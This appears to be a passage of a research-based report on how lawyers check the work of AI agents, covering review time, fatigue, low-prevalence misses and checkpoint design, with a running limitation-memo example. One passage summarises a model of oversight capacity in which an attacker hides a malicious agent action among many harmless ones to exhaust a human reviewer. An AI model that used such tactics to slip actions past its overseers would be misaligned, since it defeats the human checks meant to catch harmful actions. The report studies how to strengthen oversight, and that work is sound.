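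*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system for locating errors in records. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it beat the best competing method by 18 percentage points on TRAIL's research records. It cost two to three times as much to run, partly because ruling out a type of error can require examining the whole record.

Longer records are still difficult for models to check. Rahman and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on runs of up to 200 steps. The best found the first mistake in 26.8% of software engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. Stronger models have appeared since, so the best current systems would probably score higher. A small model that the researchers trained specifically for this task did better than all six, so size may not be what matters most.

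These percentages depend heavily on what counts as the faulty step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that in one set of customer service runs, a program that always named the last step would have been right 96% of the time. The failures were mostly omissions, and the labels marked the step where the agent gave up. An AI judge scored worse than this program because it tended to name an earlier cause, which would often be more useful to a lawyer.

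A model reading the record of the limitation memo would also need enough information to check it. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) examined 2,790 records of agents doing research and found at least one error in 67.7% of them. Its test set includes only errors that a reader could verify from the record itself. The wrong date might not qualify, because the log gives the name of the delivery email but not its contents. A model with access only to the log could question the invoice date but couldn't find the right one.

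A model that is right half the time could still help reviewers decide where to look first, but its answer would be a poor reason to skip the rest of the record. Most of these tests also used runs that had already failed. When Rahman and colleagues asked models whether a run had failed at all, every model either raised too many false alarms or missed too many real failures.

### What lawyers miss when they review documents

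Researchers have studied lawyers' accuracy at a related task for decades. In litigation, each side may have to search a large collection of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Researchers have compared what reviewers found with what the collection contained and with what other reviewers found.

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied a lawsuit with about 40,000 documents. The lawyers wanted at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request, and they kept asking for new searches until they believed they had them. On average, the searches had found about 20%. The lawyers could judge the retrieved documents well enough, but they couldn't tell from those documents how many others the searches had missed. A lawyer who reads the six cases an agent selected has the same problem.

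Reviewers who read every document also disagree. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, had two new teams review a sample of 5,000 documents from a collection that lawyers had already reviewed for a merger investigation. Each team picked out only about half of the documents the original reviewers had marked as relevant.

*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared manual review with software-assisted methods on five review tasks. Manual reviewers found an average of 59% of the relevant documents, and the assisted methods found 77%. The manual reviewers also marked many more irrelevant documents as relevant.

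Judging a document's relevance is different from finding a mistake in an argument. Many documents are borderline, so some of the disagreement between reviewers is reasonable. The date the consultancy delivered its report is a matter of fact, and a lawyer who opened the email would almost certainly read it correctly. These studies are better evidence of whether the lawyer would open it. Reviewers with legal training overlooked a large share of what they were looking for, and the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study were satisfied with their searches when most of the relevant documents were still missing.

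## What do time pressure and fatigue do to the check?

Finding the wrong date in the limitation memo takes time and attention as well as skill. Participants in the last of the Microsoft studies had about five minutes for each answer and no other work to do, but a supervising lawyer may reach the memo late in the afternoon, after reviewing four others, while a client waits for it.

### A time budget for the memo

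The figures in this budget are assumptions. Suppose each of the twelve steps leaves 500 words in the record, and the lawyer reads 238 words a minute, a common estimate for adults reading English non-fiction silently. The lawyer also opens eight sources (the memo's seven authorities and the client's file) and spends ten minutes on each.

| Task | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the record | 6,000 words | 25 minutes |
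| Open the sources | 8 sources at 10 minutes each | 80 minutes |
| Check one memo | | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Check five memos | | 8 hours 45 minutes |

Checking five memos would fill a working day. The estimated reading time is probably too low, because it leaves no time to stop and think. Annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes for each TRAIL record, and those records were fairly short.

Ten minutes per source is also an average. The delivery email takes about a minute, while a long judgment could take half an hour. A lawyer could save time by checking only that each case exists. However, *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), which examines how well AI models verify citations, warns that this may miss errors about what a case supports.

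A lawyer with only an hour can either read the record first and check three sources in the remaining 35 minutes, or skip the record and check six. Either way, the lawyer could run out of time before opening the delivery email.

A twelve-step record is also short by current standards. The evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. If the limitation memo would take a lawyer four hours, a 27-hour task is nearly seven times as long. A record that grew in proportion would have about 40,000 words and take nearly three hours to read, not counting the time needed to check sources.

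METR's tasks are largely software tasks with checkable answers, so the figure doesn't apply directly to law. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that a program can test software and errors surface quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified practitioner's assessment. Agents may therefore improve more slowly at law, but lawyers also have fewer ways to speed up the check.

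*From Process to Evidence* (2026) lists what a lawyer can do when verification is costly:

- Decline the task.
- Do the work without the tool.
- Split the task, and use the tool only for parts where its reliability is known and a lawyer can check the result.
- Verify everything, even if that means redoing the work.
- Verify what can be verified, accept the remaining risk and certify the work.

Under the paper's interpretation, professional duties permit all of these, though some may still expose the lawyer to liability. Busy lawyers will probably choose the last one most often, and its value depends on which parts they verify. A lawyer who opened all seven authorities but accepted the dates without checking them would have done most of the budgeted work and still approved the wrong memo.

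### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the need to check removes much of the benefit of using AI. He starts from two premises. Generative AI is disconnected from reality and doesn't show how it works, and lawyers have overriding duties to be honest and not to mislead a court. Any gain in efficiency therefore brings a correspondingly greater need to check the output by hand, which often leaves a negligible net value. In simplified form:

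net value = time saved in producing the work − time spent checking it

Yuvaraj explains in an article for the University of Auckland, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), that this is a hypothesis. Applying it to the time budget still leaves a gain. If the limitation memo would take four hours by hand, a lawyer who spends an hour and three quarters checking the agent's version still saves more than two hours. Some of that checking would happen anyway, since a partner would also review an associate's memo.

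The claim that checking grows "correspondingly" with efficiency needs more support. The time a reviewer needs to open the memo's seven authorities depends on their number, not on how quickly the agent found them. An agent that drafts the memo in thirty minutes instead of sixty doesn't give the reviewer more to read.

The hypothesis is more plausible when a firm uses faster drafting to take on more work. Thomson Reuters' *AI makes lawyers work more, not less* describes research in which faster work raised expectations of speed, which led people to rely more on AI and attempt more. A firm that used to produce two memos a day might then produce five, with the same lawyer checking all of them. AI would still save time on each memo, but the lawyer would spend the full day checking.

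In Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a practitioner replied to Yuvaraj in November 2025 that lawyers already verify everything, including junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports. The practitioner considers editing a draft of perhaps 60% quality faster than starting from a blank page, even with verification. The practitioner adds that many litigators never read the cases they cite, that general chatbots are the wrong tool for legal research, that people make mistakes too, and that Yuvaraj's paper relies on outdated tests of the technology.

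The point about existing duties is right, but it doesn't show how long the check takes. The practitioner faults Yuvaraj for having no time-and-motion data, yet gives no timings to support the claim that editing is faster. The admission that many litigators don't read their cases also weakens the reply. If those lawyers have not been checking, proper verification will add to their work.

A reader commenting below the article raises two objections. The first is that confirming that an invented case doesn't exist may take a long time, though this matters less with systems that draw on a legal database, because their citations are mostly real. The second, stronger objection is that the lawyer also has to check what the AI left out. Looking for a missing case can mean repeating the research, and the check may then take as long as the original work would have.

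The balance also depends on the task. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes verification as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. The memo is short, but it counts as core legal work because a wrong answer about a limitation period can end a client's claim.

### What the trials timed

Controlled trials provide better evidence about time saved, but most measure the person who produces the work, not the one who approves it.

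In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz assigned four tasks to 60 law students, 59 of whom finished. Each student used GPT-4 for two tasks and no AI for the other two. The researchers graded the work without knowing who had written it or whether the student had used AI.

| Task | Average time without AI | Average time with GPT-4 | Reduction | Change in grade (4-point scale) |
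|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 161 minutes | 122 minutes | 24.1% | +0.17 |
| Contract | 70 minutes | 48 minutes | 32.1% | +0.24 |
| Employee handbook section | 37 minutes | 29 minutes | 21.1% | +0.07 |
| Client memo | 244 minutes | 216 minutes | 11.8% | −0.07 |

The students recorded their own time and were told to stop when they would feel comfortable submitting the work to a supervising attorney. The times therefore include any checking the students did themselves, but not the supervisor's review.

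The client memo is the task most like the limitation memo, and it had the smallest percentage reduction in time, about 29 minutes. If each source takes ten minutes to check, a supervisor who opened three more authorities because a student had used AI would use up the whole saving. A supervisor's time also costs more than a student's. Yuvaraj's hypothesis looks fairly plausible for this task.

But the trial took place in 2023, and Choi and colleagues expected better tools and more practice to produce larger gains. Their expectation held up in a second trial, in which 127 students from two law schools worked without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that draws on a database of sources (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, 2025). Productivity rose significantly in five of six tasks, by 50% to 130%. According to LawSites' *Another new study of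 legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), both tools also substantially improved quality in four of the six.

These gains are much larger than in the first trial, and students using Vincent AI produced no more hallucinations than students working without AI. But the headline productivity figures don't separate drafting from checking, so they don't show how much time a supervisor should set aside for checking.

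The third trial required students who used AI to check its output. Four professors at the University of Minnesota, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, gave about 100 law students five legal sources and up to 75 minutes to summarize the rule. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Schwarcz explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that these students had to read the sources, check the AI's output against them and ask it follow-up questions. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* reports that they still finished faster than the other students and that their work was 50% to 70% better.

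This is good evidence against the strongest version of the paradox, because the students had time to check and still came out ahead. But they were given only five sources. A lawyer who asks an agent to search a whole database has to consider cases that nobody selected in advance.

None of the three trials tested practising lawyers supervising an agent. The participants worked on the task themselves and already knew the facts when they read the AI's text. A partner who receives a finished memo has to learn the facts before judging whether the agent used them correctly.

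### Looking for something that is rarely there

A lawyer who has set aside enough time may still stop paying attention. Psychologists study one form of this problem in vigilance experiments, where people watch for brief, infrequent signals over a long period and tend to detect fewer of them as time passes.

A lawyer who follows an agent's progress display is in a similar position. Someone reading a finished record is better off, because the entries don't disappear. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes this distinction for cancer screening, where the image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. But people still miss rare items in images that stay in view.

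In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of trials containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Later experiments found the same effect in trained radiologists and transport security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people miss 40% or more of targets when at most 10% of trials contain one.

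Researchers have proposed several causes. In some experiments, people become used to answering "absent" and respond before they have finished looking. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues that people's minds wander more often when there is seldom anything to find. A lawyer reviewing legal records might likewise click "approve" out of habit after twenty sound memos, or read the step 2 entry while thinking about another client.

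The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and slowing people's responses. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right, but this also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* still describes the effect as stubborn.

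A firm could copy the successful remedy by giving reviewers a practice set of memos with known errors and telling them what they missed. The reviewers might then also question sound memos more often.

Compared with someone searching an image, a lawyer reading a legal record has minutes instead of seconds, can look things up and may know that dates often cause trouble in limitation cases. But the invoice date is harder to catch than a weapon in a bag, even for someone looking straight at it, because it looks wrong only to a reader who knows what starts the limitation period. The experiments make it likely that rare errors are easier to miss in legal work too, but they can't show how much easier.

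### Why a better agent can be harder to check

As agents improve, reviewers see fewer errors and may become worse at catching the ones that remain. To use made-up numbers, a firm's reviewers might miss 10% of wrong memos when half of all memos are wrong, but 40% when only 1% are.

| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong memos | 500 | 10 |
| Share of wrong memos missed | 10% | 40% |
| Wrong memos caught | 450 | 6 |
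| Wrong memos sent to clients | 50 | 4 |
| Review time for each error caught | About 4 hours | About 290 hours |

The last row uses the budget of an hour and three quarters for each memo. Clients are much better off with the strong agent, because only four wrong memos reach them instead of 50. Lawyers miss errors at four times the rate when they review the strong agent's memos, but it makes only one-fiftieth as many errors. These figures therefore give a firm no reason to prefer a less accurate agent to keep its lawyers alert.

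But a client who receives one of the four wrong memos gets less protection from the lawyer's review than the firm might expect. The firm also has a strong reason to cut back on a check that takes about 290 hours to catch one error. Whether it should depends on how much an error costs. The check is well worth 290 hours of a lawyer's time if the average wrong memo costs a client $1 million, but not if the typical error is a misspelt name.

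Individual reviewers have a similar incentive. Choi and colleagues cite Dell'Acqua's 2021 field experiment with recruiters, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, for the argument that people have less reason to make an effort and stay attentive as AI improves. In a survey of 380 law students in India, part of *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), those who had encountered fabricated citations reported checking AI output more often than those who hadn't. This doesn't establish that the experience caused the checking, since students who check more will also find more fabrications. If encountering fabrications does lead people to check more, lawyers whose tools never invent a case may gradually lose the habit of checking.

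The errors that remain may also be harder to recognise. A fabricated case is easy to expose by looking it up, but errors of judgment are harder to catch. An essay abstracted in beSpacific's *Thinking Like A Lawyer In The Age Of Generative AI* argues that lawyers struggle to understand AI's answers to complex or unfamiliar problems well enough to evaluate them, even when every source is real.

A confident tone doesn't help the reviewer tell good answers from bad ones either. The Indian study also tested AI models on contract law. The models did well on established principles but made confident mistakes about recent changes to statutes, with a high-confidence error rate of up to 31.7%.

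### Deadlines and tired reviewers

Anchoring, an effect related to automation bias, means that people judge a question differently after seeing someone else's answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. In the limitation memo, the lawyer sees the date, 20 November 2020, before deciding whether it is right.

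One remedy they list is to have reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's. A lawyer could open the client's file, write down the date the claim arose, and only then read the memo. That would take a few minutes, but a lawyer with a deadline is likely to skip it.

Time pressure appears to increase reliance on AI. Lawyers Weekly's *Cognitive surrender* describes an experiment in which time pressure tripled the likelihood that people would stop reasoning and adopt an AI's answer as their own. The figure is difficult to apply to law firms because the article gives no starting rate for this result, and tripling a rate of 3% has very different consequences from tripling a rate of 30%. The article is also about litigation and reports the experiment second-hand.

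The last stage of the Minnesota trial was a legal task. After about two and a half hours of tasks, all the students had 20 minutes to use Gemini to improve a memo they had written without AI. Students with weaker drafts often improved them, but many with strong drafts made them worse.

Schwarcz suspects that the stronger students were tired and short of time, and deferred too much to the AI. The AI may have changed their wording in small ways that made the analysis less precise, and they may have missed the changes because they already knew what they had meant to write. He calls this speculation, and it can't be confirmed from the study because no group revised the memo while rested, with an hour to spare, or without AI.

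Part of the decline could also be regression to the mean. A student whose first draft scored unusually well probably had some luck with the topic or the grading, and would on average score a little lower the next time even without AI.

The researchers nevertheless advise lawyers not to use AI under artificially tight deadlines or when they are mentally tired. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* quotes this advice and adds examples of lawyers who were sanctioned after turning to AI as a last resort. Its author commented on a draft of the study. The advice is sensible but hard to follow, because a tight deadline is one of the main reasons to use an agent. A firm may find it easier to schedule the check, for example by running the agent overnight and reviewing its work in the morning.

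### When more approvals make a system less safe

Firms could respond to all these problems by asking lawyers to approve more of the agent's steps. That could backfire if the extra approvals tire the lawyers out.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this trade-off for coding agents. A program called a guard scores the risk of each proposed action from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a chosen threshold go ahead automatically and the rest go to a human reviewer, so a lower threshold sends the reviewer more actions.

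The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until reaching a fixed capacity, then becomes less reliable with each further item:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, items reviewed − capacity))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 items. The chance of catching one falls to 60% by the 45th item and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions, such as deleting files and deploying software, each of which he had labelled as safe, needing approval or needing to be blocked. The safest setting sent an intermediate number of actions to the reviewer. Dangerous actions go ahead automatically if the guard sends too few, and they get through later if it sends too many, because routine items use up the reviewer's attention.

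| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions reviewed at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 items | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 items | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Suppose a lawyer with a capacity of 25 approves every step of five twelve-step memos in one sitting. Under the same formula, the lawyer is certain to catch an error in step 2 of the first memo, which is the second approval. The chance falls to 74% for step 2 of the fourth memo, the 38th approval, and to 50% for step 2 of the fifth memo, the 50th approval.

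These numbers illustrate the model and don't predict how a lawyer would perform. Turan tested no human reviewers. He assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and says the result follows directly from that assumption. The formula has no term for rest, so breaks wouldn't help the simulated reviewer. Real reviewers also make mistakes when they are fresh. About two thirds of the actions Turan used were dangerous because he deliberately chose hard cases, whereas most steps in a legal record are probably sound.

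The result also depends on the guard being able to tell risky actions from safe ones. If the guard picked items at random, the reviewer would catch the largest number of dangerous actions by looking at everything, since even the exhausted reviewer in the model catches one in five. Reviewing less is safer only if the items left out are mostly harmless. A law firm would need a good way to decide which steps a lawyer can skip. A guard could easily give "Extract facts and dates" a low score because it sounds like clerical work.

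Turan also simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a guard that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. With a guard that sends only 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions. The same effect can occur in a legal record without an attacker, because an agent that repeats searches and redoes drafts will generate many harmless entries.

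### Does supervising agents erode the skill it requires?

A tired lawyer can recover overnight, but Mitchell and colleagues also worry about a slower loss of skill, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over.

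They argue that people who use agents do less of the underlying work, such as looking for evidence and considering other explanations, and so lose skill or, if they are new to the field, may never acquire it. These users also become less aware of what the system is doing, yet they still have to intervene in the rare cases that need the most expertise. A lawyer who knows that the claim arose on delivery of the report may have learned this by writing limitation memos, which the agent now writes.

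Time pressure and fatigue add a further risk if developers train an agent on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that discourage close reading.

The short-term part of this argument is reasonably well supported, since it agrees with research on attention and with developers' reports about approving agents' actions. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is much weaker. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on other people's studies and users' own accounts. One study it cites found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model. Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence, and lower connectivity during assisted writing doesn't show that people will later be worse at finding errors.

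The Minnesota trial suggests the opposite. After the first task, all the students applied the rule to a new set of facts without AI. Those who had used Gemini earlier did better, although the researchers had predicted that they would do worse because they would have absorbed less of the material. The advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of each student's first summary, which suggests that AI had helped the Gemini users understand the rule.

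That result is good evidence against the idea that any use of AI prevents learning. It is much weaker evidence about learning over a career, because the whole experiment took about three hours and the students had instructions to check the AI against the sources, which is a more active use than approving a finished memo. Schwarcz says there is still no data on long-term skills, and he continues to ban AI for his first-year students. He expects less risk for senior lawyers, whose skills are already established, but he hasn't tested that.

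Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a plan. Their argument is stronger for agents that send emails or edit files than for agents that write memos. The limitation memo is still a document for a lawyer to evaluate, and lawyers have long evaluated documents that other people wrote.

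They also argue that better logs and explanations are necessary but won't solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong or anchor the reader, and no interface cures the fatigue of a long session. Their organisational remedies include enforced breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and having experts regularly do the work without AI. A law firm could, for example, have each associate write one limitation memo in ten without AI. The firm would lose some of the time the agent saves, but its lawyers would still know what starts the limitation period.

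A firm could also monitor its reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the work becomes more complex. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to satisfy the measure. The measure is also ambiguous, because a lawyer who now checks a limitation memo in twenty minutes instead of an hour may have stopped reading carefully, or may have learned to save time by opening the delivery email first.

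## Do stage-by-stage checkpoints work better than one review at the end?

If a lawyer reviews the limitation memo only after the agent has finished, the agent will have taken ten more steps after getting the date wrong. A firm could instead stop the agent for review at checkpoints along the way.

Checkpoints can save a lot of rework when an agent often makes errors early in a task. There is much less evidence that they help people notice more errors, and the main experiments didn't involve lawyers.

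### How errors add up over twelve steps

Suppose each of the memo's twelve steps is right 98% of the time, and an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error in another. The chance that a run contains no error is:

0.98¹² ≈ 0.78

About 22% of memos would contain at least one error, even though each step looks very reliable on its own. For 95% of memos to be error-free, each step would have to be right about 99.6% of the time.

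Under the same assumptions, about 59 of every 1,000 memos would have their first error in steps 1 to 3, and about 32 in steps 11 and 12. The early errors do more damage because the agent builds on them. A wrong date at step 2 can affect every later step, while a badly worded sentence at step 11 affects only the draft.

Errors in real runs are probably not independent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models make more mistakes when the text they are working from contains their own earlier errors. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering had less of it. But agents sometimes go back and correct their errors, so the true share of sound memos could be either lower or higher than 78%.

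Legal agents seem to do worse than 98% per step. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models 413 open-ended questions about US law, with tools for searching the web and case law. An answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion that experts had set and its cited authorities passed a check. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of the questions correctly. A task with twelve independent steps would have about the same success rate if each step were right 93% of the time. Stronger models have appeared since, and an answer that fails only because it omits one authority may still be useful to a lawyer who knows which one.

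An early error can also stay hidden for a long time. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the typical gap between the error and the visible failure was two thirds of the run, which would be about eight steps of the memo.

### Four checks for the limitation memo

A firm could divide the memo into four stages and have a lawyer check each one.

| Check | What the lawyer sees | Question to answer | What the lawyer must open |
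|---|---|---|---|
| Facts check, after step 3 | The restated question, the facts and dates with their sources, and the governing law | Is this what the client needs to know, and do the facts match the file? | The contract, delivery email, survey report and last invoice |
| Authorities check, after step 8 | The limitation rule, the chosen cases with their holdings and later treatment, and the rejected cases | Do these authorities support the rule, and is an important one missing? | The statute and six cases |
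| Application check, after step 10 | The calculation of the deadline and the counterarguments | Does the period start from the event whose date the agent used? | The delivery email, and the authority that says when the period starts |
| Final review, after step 12 | The whole memo | Does the memo answer the client's question, and does each part fit the others? | Anything that has changed since the earlier checks |

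The lawyer checks the facts right after the error, but will catch the wrong date only by comparing the agent's summary with the client's file and recognising that the period starts on delivery. The summary alone, "Claim arose 20 November 2020 (invoice 5)", gives the lawyer little reason to object.

The order of the steps makes this harder. The agent doesn't look up the limitation rule until step 4, so at the facts check the lawyer sees nothing on the screen that shows which event matters. The agent would do better to list the delivery on 3 March 2020 and the five invoices as separate events, and leave open which one starts the period. The application check then gives the lawyer another chance to check the date, this time with the rule beside it.

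If a lawyer catches the wrong date at the facts check, the agent has to redo only steps 2 and 3. If the lawyer catches it at the final review, the agent has to redo steps 2 to 12. The nine extra steps don't take much computer time, since the agent in the example got from step 2 to step 12 in only 29 minutes.

The lawyer's time matters more, because by the final review the lawyer may have spent 70 minutes opening seven authorities for a memo that reaches the wrong conclusion. Those authorities would still be good law, but the corrected memo would have to address whether anything extended the deadline, and the lawyer would need to check new authorities on that point.

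The checks themselves needn't take much longer than a single review. At the reading speed and ten minutes per source assumed in the earlier time budget, the facts check takes about 16 minutes, the authorities check 80, and the other two about four minutes each. The total is still an hour and three quarters. But the lawyer also needs time to return to the matter three more times and remember where it stood.

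Finding the error is also not enough if the agent repeats it. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule about when to stop, so the agent would have gone wrong again. When agents changed course after a warning, they typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it. A lawyer at the facts check should therefore tell the agent that the period runs from delivery on 3 March 2020, because an agent told only to check the dates again might produce the same date with a better explanation.

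### How much work does an early check save?

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a method for deciding where to put checkpoints. They first watched eight people supervise agents on everyday tasks. When something looked wrong, people usually went back to the start of the record, looked for the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The cost of running to the next checkpoint is roughly:

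expected time = time to confirm + chance of an error × (time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo the affected steps)

The full calculation adds the expected time for the rest of the task. A program works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints that give the lowest total time. In one example, a task has five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and every check or repair of a step takes the same time. Once the user has approved step 1, the program schedules checks after steps 2 and 3, then lets the agent run steps 4 and 5 without a check between them.

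A simpler calculation shows how much agent work the four checks would save on the limitation memo. It assumes that the lawyer finds every error and that the agent gets the redone steps right. If a check comes after a stretch of *n* steps, and each step is right with probability *p*, the average number of steps the agent must redo is:

*n* − (*p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ)

| Each step is right | Memos with no error | Steps redone per memo, final review only | Steps redone per memo, four checks |
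|---|---|---|---|
| 93% of the time | 42% | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 98% of the time | 78% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 99.5% of the time | 94% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

At 98%, the three extra checks save an average of one step per memo, or about three minutes of the agent's time. That saving alone doesn't justify the checks for a firm with a fairly reliable agent. The firm needs evidence that they help the lawyer catch more errors, or avoid enough wasted checking to make up for the interruptions.

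Zhou and colleagues also tested their method with 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with intermediate checks and once with only a final check.

Intermediate checks reduced the average time to complete a task correctly from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. The benefit depended heavily on where the error was:

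- For early errors, the checks saved about 29% of the time.
- For errors in the middle, they saved about 2%.
- For late errors, they added 4.5%.

Each confirmation took 38% less time, because people had to consider only the most recent steps. In a survey afterwards, 39 of the 48 people preferred the intermediate checks.

This is encouraging for the facts check, because the wrong date is an early error. But participants spent 78% of their time waiting for the agent, and much of the saving came from having less work to redo. A lawyer who does something else while the agent runs wouldn't gain much from that. Participants also had good reason to look for errors, because six of the seven tasks each person supervised contained one.

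The published results measure time and preference, and don't show whether intermediate checks reduced the number of errors people missed. The method also assumes that reviewers can tell from a check whether the work is right. That assumption is reasonable when the error is a wrong item in a shopping cart, but poor when it is a wrong date that looks plausible.

### Approving the plan before the agent starts

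Some legal products already have a checkpoint before the first step, where the user approves the agent's plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this arrangement with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency or booking a flight. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and change each action as the agent worked, some could do both and some could do neither. Three of the six plans were flawed.

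Editing improved one of the flawed plans. The agent had put two currency transactions in one step, but it could carry out only one action per step. Nobody who had to accept that plan got a correct result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. But people also damaged good plans. When the task was to set an alarm, the agent succeeded 95% of the time on its own and 75% of the time when people could edit its plan.

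Checking each action helped most when the agent planned a trip to Japan. The plan was right, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people intervene during the work raised the success rate from 6% to only 23%. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement consistently improved the results, and both made the work more demanding.

The flawed plans looked convincing enough that only 3% to 21% of the participants who couldn't edit them said they distrusted one, depending on the task and the group. Even with a high-quality plan, the agent failed in 235 of 717 cases. In about half of those failures, it chose the right action but got a detail wrong, as in the limitation memo.

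The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so its failure rates are out of date. The findings about how participants behaved are probably less dated, because people still have to judge a plan before they know what the agent will do with it. Today's plans are also likely to look even more convincing.

### Working in turns

A person can also take part in the work itself. *Cocoa* (2024) describes a system in which a researcher and an agent share a plan, and either can carry out any step. Sixteen researchers tried both Cocoa and a chat-based agent on their own research questions. They found Cocoa easier to steer (a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3) and spent less of the session passively inspecting output (34%, compared with 54%), but they did not rate its output as significantly more useful.

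Some participants checked and trimmed the list of papers the agent had found before letting it continue, which resembles the authorities check. They didn't want later steps to rely on papers they would have thrown out. Two others preferred to let the agent run, because they could read the early results while it worked on the next ones.

Seven of the researchers then used the system for a week on real projects. They assigned themselves more steps than they had in the laboratory, especially making strategic decisions and developing arguments. A lawyer could keep the choice of starting date and let the agent do the searches. That might be safer than approving the agent's choice, since the lawyer would have to open the file to choose a date. *Cocoa* didn't measure how many errors people caught, so this remains a guess.

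*Magentic-UI* (2025), which introduced the agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later studied, tested whether help during a task improves the result. The agent completed 30.3% of 162 test tasks alone and 51.9% when it could consult a simulated user, an AI model with extra information about each task.

That is a large improvement, but it came from information the agent didn't have. The simulated user had access to a plan written by a person who had solved the task, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. A second simulated user, which had no extra information but ran on a stronger model, raised completion to 42.6%. A lawyer who has opened the client's file, or who knows limitation law better than the agent, could improve the memo in the same way. A lawyer who has only read the agent's summary can add little.

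### What can go wrong at a checkpoint

A lawyer supervising five limitation memos would have to stop 20 times instead of five. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 77% of participants disagreed that intermediate checks disrupted their work, but they had no other work to do. A lawyer who has to leave a client call to approve a list of dates would probably find the checks more disruptive.

Users of the popular agent OpenClaw seem fairly content with approvals. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analysed 73,093 posts by OpenClaw users. The user's concern was met in 67.7% of posts about approvals and other human oversight, compared with 54.6% of all posts. An AI model classified the posts, and people who post about an agent aren't typical users, so this is only weak evidence that users tolerate being interrupted for approval.

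People are more willing to be interrupted for important decisions. Half of the 12 people who tested the system in *Magentic-UI* thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but several wanted to approve payments. Two said they would rather answer several questions at once than have them spread out. The design for the limitation memo follows this preference by having the lawyer check the facts, the question and the governing law together.

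More checkpoints also mean more chances to approve by habit, and approval fatigue can make the later checks worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an agent could start with frequent checks and ask for fewer as the user confirms that its steps are right. But if a lawyer approves without looking, the software will count that as a success and ask less often. It would be safer to count an approval only when the lawyer also gives an answer from the file, such as the delivery date.

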